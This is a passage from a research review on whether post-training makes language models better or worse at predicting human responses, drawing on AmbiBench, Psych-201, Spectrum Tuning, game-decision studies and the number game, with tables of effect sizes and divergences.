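It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond the benchmark. The test features were new to davinci, but every sentence still had two varying features, exactly one of which determined the label, and the same ten indoor places appear in all three sentence templates. Davinci could have learned to identify the two varying features and check which one changes with the labels. That procedure would work on any pair of AmbiBench features but might fail with three candidate rules, or with the film and restaurant reviews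 that Si and colleagues used, where a strong preference for sentiment can interfere.

The experiment also does not show that davinci became more like people. Before fine-tuning, it was less accurate than the human participants, and afterwards it matched a model that had outperformed them. Its accuracy must have passed the human level during fine-tuning, but even at that point it could have been making quite different mistakes from theirs.

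### Predicting answers in Psych-201

Binz and colleagues directly measured how well models match human responses. Their Psych-201 dataset contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. They invited researchers to contribute transcripts, then tested models on participants whose transcripts they had set aside.

In one transcript, the participant must press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. The participant correctly presses R for "descentmajor" and E for "bloodshed", but also presses R for "seaplane", which is a real word. A model that gives E a probability of 99% for "seaplane" favors the correct answer, but it gets a very poor score because the participant pressed R. On AmbiBench, the same confidence in the correct label would have been a strength.

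The experimenters compared base and post-trained versions of models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. For each experiment, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Averaged over the experiments, post-training reduced the match with people by a d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. The effect was consistent across families and sizes, with the base version matching people more closely in almost every direct comparison.

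The difference was also small. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.14 raises this to 54%. These averages could hide larger effects in particular experiments, but they don't suggest that a typical post-trained model responds in a radically different way from its base model.

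The loss was greater in newer models. The table shows the average gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their base versions.

| Generation | Reduction in match with people (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved from one generation to the next, so the gap could have grown even if the instruction-tuned models also improved, but more slowly. Still, the trend makes it less surprising that research from 2022 and 2026 gives different impressions of further training. If early post-training resembled Qwen2's, it may have reduced human likeness very little. But nobody appears to have measured this for the GPT-3 models, and OpenAI's methods may have had different effects from Qwen's.

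### Where the match got worse

Post-training made models match people less closely in every kind of experiment, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language experiments because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

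The pattern matters here because some of the language experiments resemble ambiguous prompts. Psych-201 includes data on how people interpret "some" and "or", and on how they learn a category from feedback. But most of its tasks are clear from the start, because each transcript begins with the participants' instructions. The average of 0.11 therefore mostly reflects how people carry out a task they understand, and it could be larger or smaller for prompts that leave the task open. The early trials of the category experiments would be a better guide, since several rules still fit at that stage.

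The prompt format doesn't seem to explain the loss. Post-trained models usually receive text in a chat format, but the main results use plain transcripts. When the experimenters switched to each model's own chat format, the post-trained models did even worse, especially the Qwen3 models.

Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, didn't help much either. It changed the match by between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and post-trained models. Asking an assistant to imagine a particular person will therefore probably do little to recover human-like answers, at least for predicting individuals.

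### Confidence and the choice of answer

Overconfidence may explain part of the loss, but post-training must also have changed some of the models' preferred answers. If post-trained models preferred the same answers as base models and were only too confident in them, like the 99% model in the earlier 70/30 example, their preferred answers would match people's choices at least as often as those of base models do. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-training lowered this accuracy too. The check doesn't show how much of the loss comes from changed answers and how much from overconfidence.

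A formula that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use to interpret their own results shows how training could cause both. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of this training is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

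where π₀(x) is the base model's probability for answer x, r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the base model gives the majority reading 70% and the minority reading 30%.

| Answer with the higher reward | Difference in reward | Probability of the majority reading after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 70% |
| Majority reading | 3.75β | 99% |
| Minority reading | 2β | 24% |

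In the second row, the model becomes overconfident but its most likely answer stays the same. In the third, it switches to the answer that most people reject, which would make it less accurate at predicting people's answers. If raters liked both readings equally, this training would leave the 70/30 split unchanged. Real training doesn't reach the ideal result exactly, and the formula doesn't cover models trained to imitate demonstrations, as text-davinci-002 was.

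To separate the two effects, experimenters could adjust each model's confidence before comparing it with people. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A T of about 5.4 would turn 99% into 70%, but no positive T would change which answer is most likely. If a post-trained model still matched people less well with the best T for each model, overconfidence could not be the reason.

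In a case study in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), base models translated ambiguous Chinese sentences in more varied ways than their instruction-tuned versions, most of which strongly favoured one interpretation. The ambiguity was in the sentences, not in the task. Variety is also only human-like if people disagree about what a sentence means, so if nearly everyone reads it the same way, the model that settles on that reading is the better match.

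### Further training that improves the match

Post-training can also make models more human-like when that is the aim. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained to predict human answers on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller version of their dataset. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur matched people better by an average d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.48, so the benefit is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

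The usual post-training methods make models less human-like, but the Centaur result shows that further training doesn't always do so. Similarly, davinci improved at finding intended tasks after training on them. In both cases, training improved the ability it targeted, and the improvement carried over to similar new material.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compare training data in a more controlled way. They fine-tuned base models on a collection of tasks with many acceptable answers, including surveys and other data on which people disagree. They also fine-tuned the same base models on about 3,900 sequences from tasks that mostly have one correct answer, and on an equal number from their own collection. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how closely the models matched people and known random processes; lower values mean a closer match.

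| Model, averaged over three families | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,900 sequences from tasks with many answers | 0.086 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,900 sequences from tasks with one answer | 0.111 |
| Fine-tuned on the full collection of tasks with many answers | 0.069 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 0.228 |

With equal amounts of data, the match got noticeably worse only when the training tasks had a single correct answer. This supports the idea that training for correct answers is part of the problem. But most of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions remains unexplained, since developers use far more data and several kinds of training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a related pattern in which models with more intensive post-training adapt less to viewpoints given in their prompts.

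### When post-trained models predict people better

The effect can also reverse in games. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a seller tells a buyer whether a product is good, and the buyer decides over 20 rounds how far to trust the seller. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the human's possible choices, and the model in each pair whose probabilities correlated better with the actual choices won.

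Base models did better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. But post-trained models did better on first rounds alone and on two further datasets without repeated play.

| Decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
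| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion could be due to chance, but the other reversals are large. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave. That improves predictions when people choose roughly what game theory recommends, as they often do in simple games, and makes them worse once people begin to retaliate or hold grudges. In games played once, the post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with game-theory solutions (0.41 on average) than the base models' predictions did (0.28).

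The base models won about five times as often as the post-trained models, whether both received plain text or both received the chat format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help, even though an assistant might otherwise give its own preferred answer.

The post-trained models' success with lotteries seems to contradict Psych-201, where post-training reduced the match in every domain, including choices about risk. The different measures could explain part of the contradiction, because a correlation penalises overconfidence much less than a log-likelihood does. The prompts also differed, because Psych-201 transcripts included the same person's earlier answers and the lottery prompts did not. Post-trained models may use those earlier answers less, which would also fit their poor results in the later rounds of the games.

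A single AmbiBench prompt contains no history of anyone's behaviour, so in that respect it is more like the lotteries than the repeated games. Post-trained models might therefore predict people's default readings quite well. But when the instruction leaves out the category, there is no textbook answer they could have learned in training.

### Matched models in the number game

The closest thing to a matched comparison on ambiguous examples comes from the number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. Sorensen and colleagues included human answers to the game in their tests of base and instruction-tuned models from three families.

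In one test, the models saw some of a participant's answers and predicted others. In another, they saw only a description and a question, and the experimenters compared the models' probabilities with the spread of human answers. To be fair to the instruction-tuned models, the experimenters tried three prompt formats in the first test and reported the best.

| Model and version | Agreement with the participant | Loss (lower is better) | Divergence from the spread of answers |
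|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 64.3% | 0.71 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 65.6% | 1.80 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 69.8% | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 71.0% | 1.28 | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 62.5% | 0.86 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 67.5% | 0.77 | 0.094 |

Instruction tuning slightly raised the rate at which each model's preferred answer matched the participant's. But it also made the loss much worse for Gemma and Qwen, and moved all three models further from the spread of human answers. Whether instruction tuning appears to make the models slightly more human-like or less so therefore depends on whether an experimenter measures only agreement or only divergence. The people and the task were the same, and each pair of models shared its pretraining, so the choice of measure alone can produce an apparent conflict.

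If people split 70/30 and a model splits 99/1, the divergence is about 0.10 with natural logarithms or 0.14 with base-2 logarithms. The instruction-tuned models' scores are therefore about what one would expect from models that put far too much probability on one answer.

None of the base models beat a coin toss, which scores 0.69, so their results are less impressive than they look next to those of the feedback-trained models. Part of their loss may have come from giving some probability to invalid answers. Their low divergence may also be partly due to uncertainty, because a model that doesn't know what to answer will stay near 50%, which keeps divergence low when people are divided. The base models avoided the worst of the overconfidence, but they didn't predict individual participants' answers well.

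Sorensen and colleagues' own training method did better. Without any number-game data in training, it lowered the loss to between 0.62 and 0.64 for all three families and raised agreement to about 70%. On this task, at least, a model could express a reasonable amount of doubt without agreeing less with people's answers.

Their wider results also suggest why further training can look helpful on one benchmark and harmful on another. On tests of general ability, which mostly have one correct answer, instruction tuning significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. On tasks where a model had to adapt to something new in the prompt, such as one person's opinions, it raised accuracy in 7 of 76 comparisons and lowered it in 35. AmbiBench has features of both, because the model must adapt to the examples, but the answer is always a simple category and only one answer is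 correct once the examples show which task is meant.

### Whether the findings conflict

The findings don't conflict, because they concern different abilities. AmbiBench measured accuracy on the intended task, using GPT-3 models that differed in more than their further training. Psych-201 measured how well newer, properly matched models predicted people's responses, including their mistakes. A feedback-trained model that finds the intended task more often than people do is likely to match them less well on the items they got wrong.

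The newer comparisons are also limited, because they only isolate the effect of post-training as a whole. Post-training can include demonstrations, human ratings and rewards for correct answers to math or programming problems, so the average loss of 0.11 can't be attributed to human feedback in particular. To find out which stage causes the loss, experimenters would have to test the same model after each stage. The Olmo family is a natural choice because its developers have made it fully open and reproducible.

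No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given AmbiBench-style prompts to people and to matched base and post-trained models. Much of the recent work with human participants, such as the block-building experiment by Bila and colleagues, tests only post-trained commercial models. Outside researchers can't add the base versions to the comparison, because the developers don't generally release them.

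Researchers could test this with open models by giving people and both the base and post-trained versions of each model the same AmbiBench prompts, with the category withheld. The prompts would first include two ambiguous examples, then enough examples to settle the task. If post-training mainly improves the use of evidence, the post-trained models should gain more accuracy than the base models as examples are added. If it also changes the default readings, the two versions should already differ on the first prompts, even after adjusting for confidence. Comparing their answers with people's would then show which version's default is closer to the human one.
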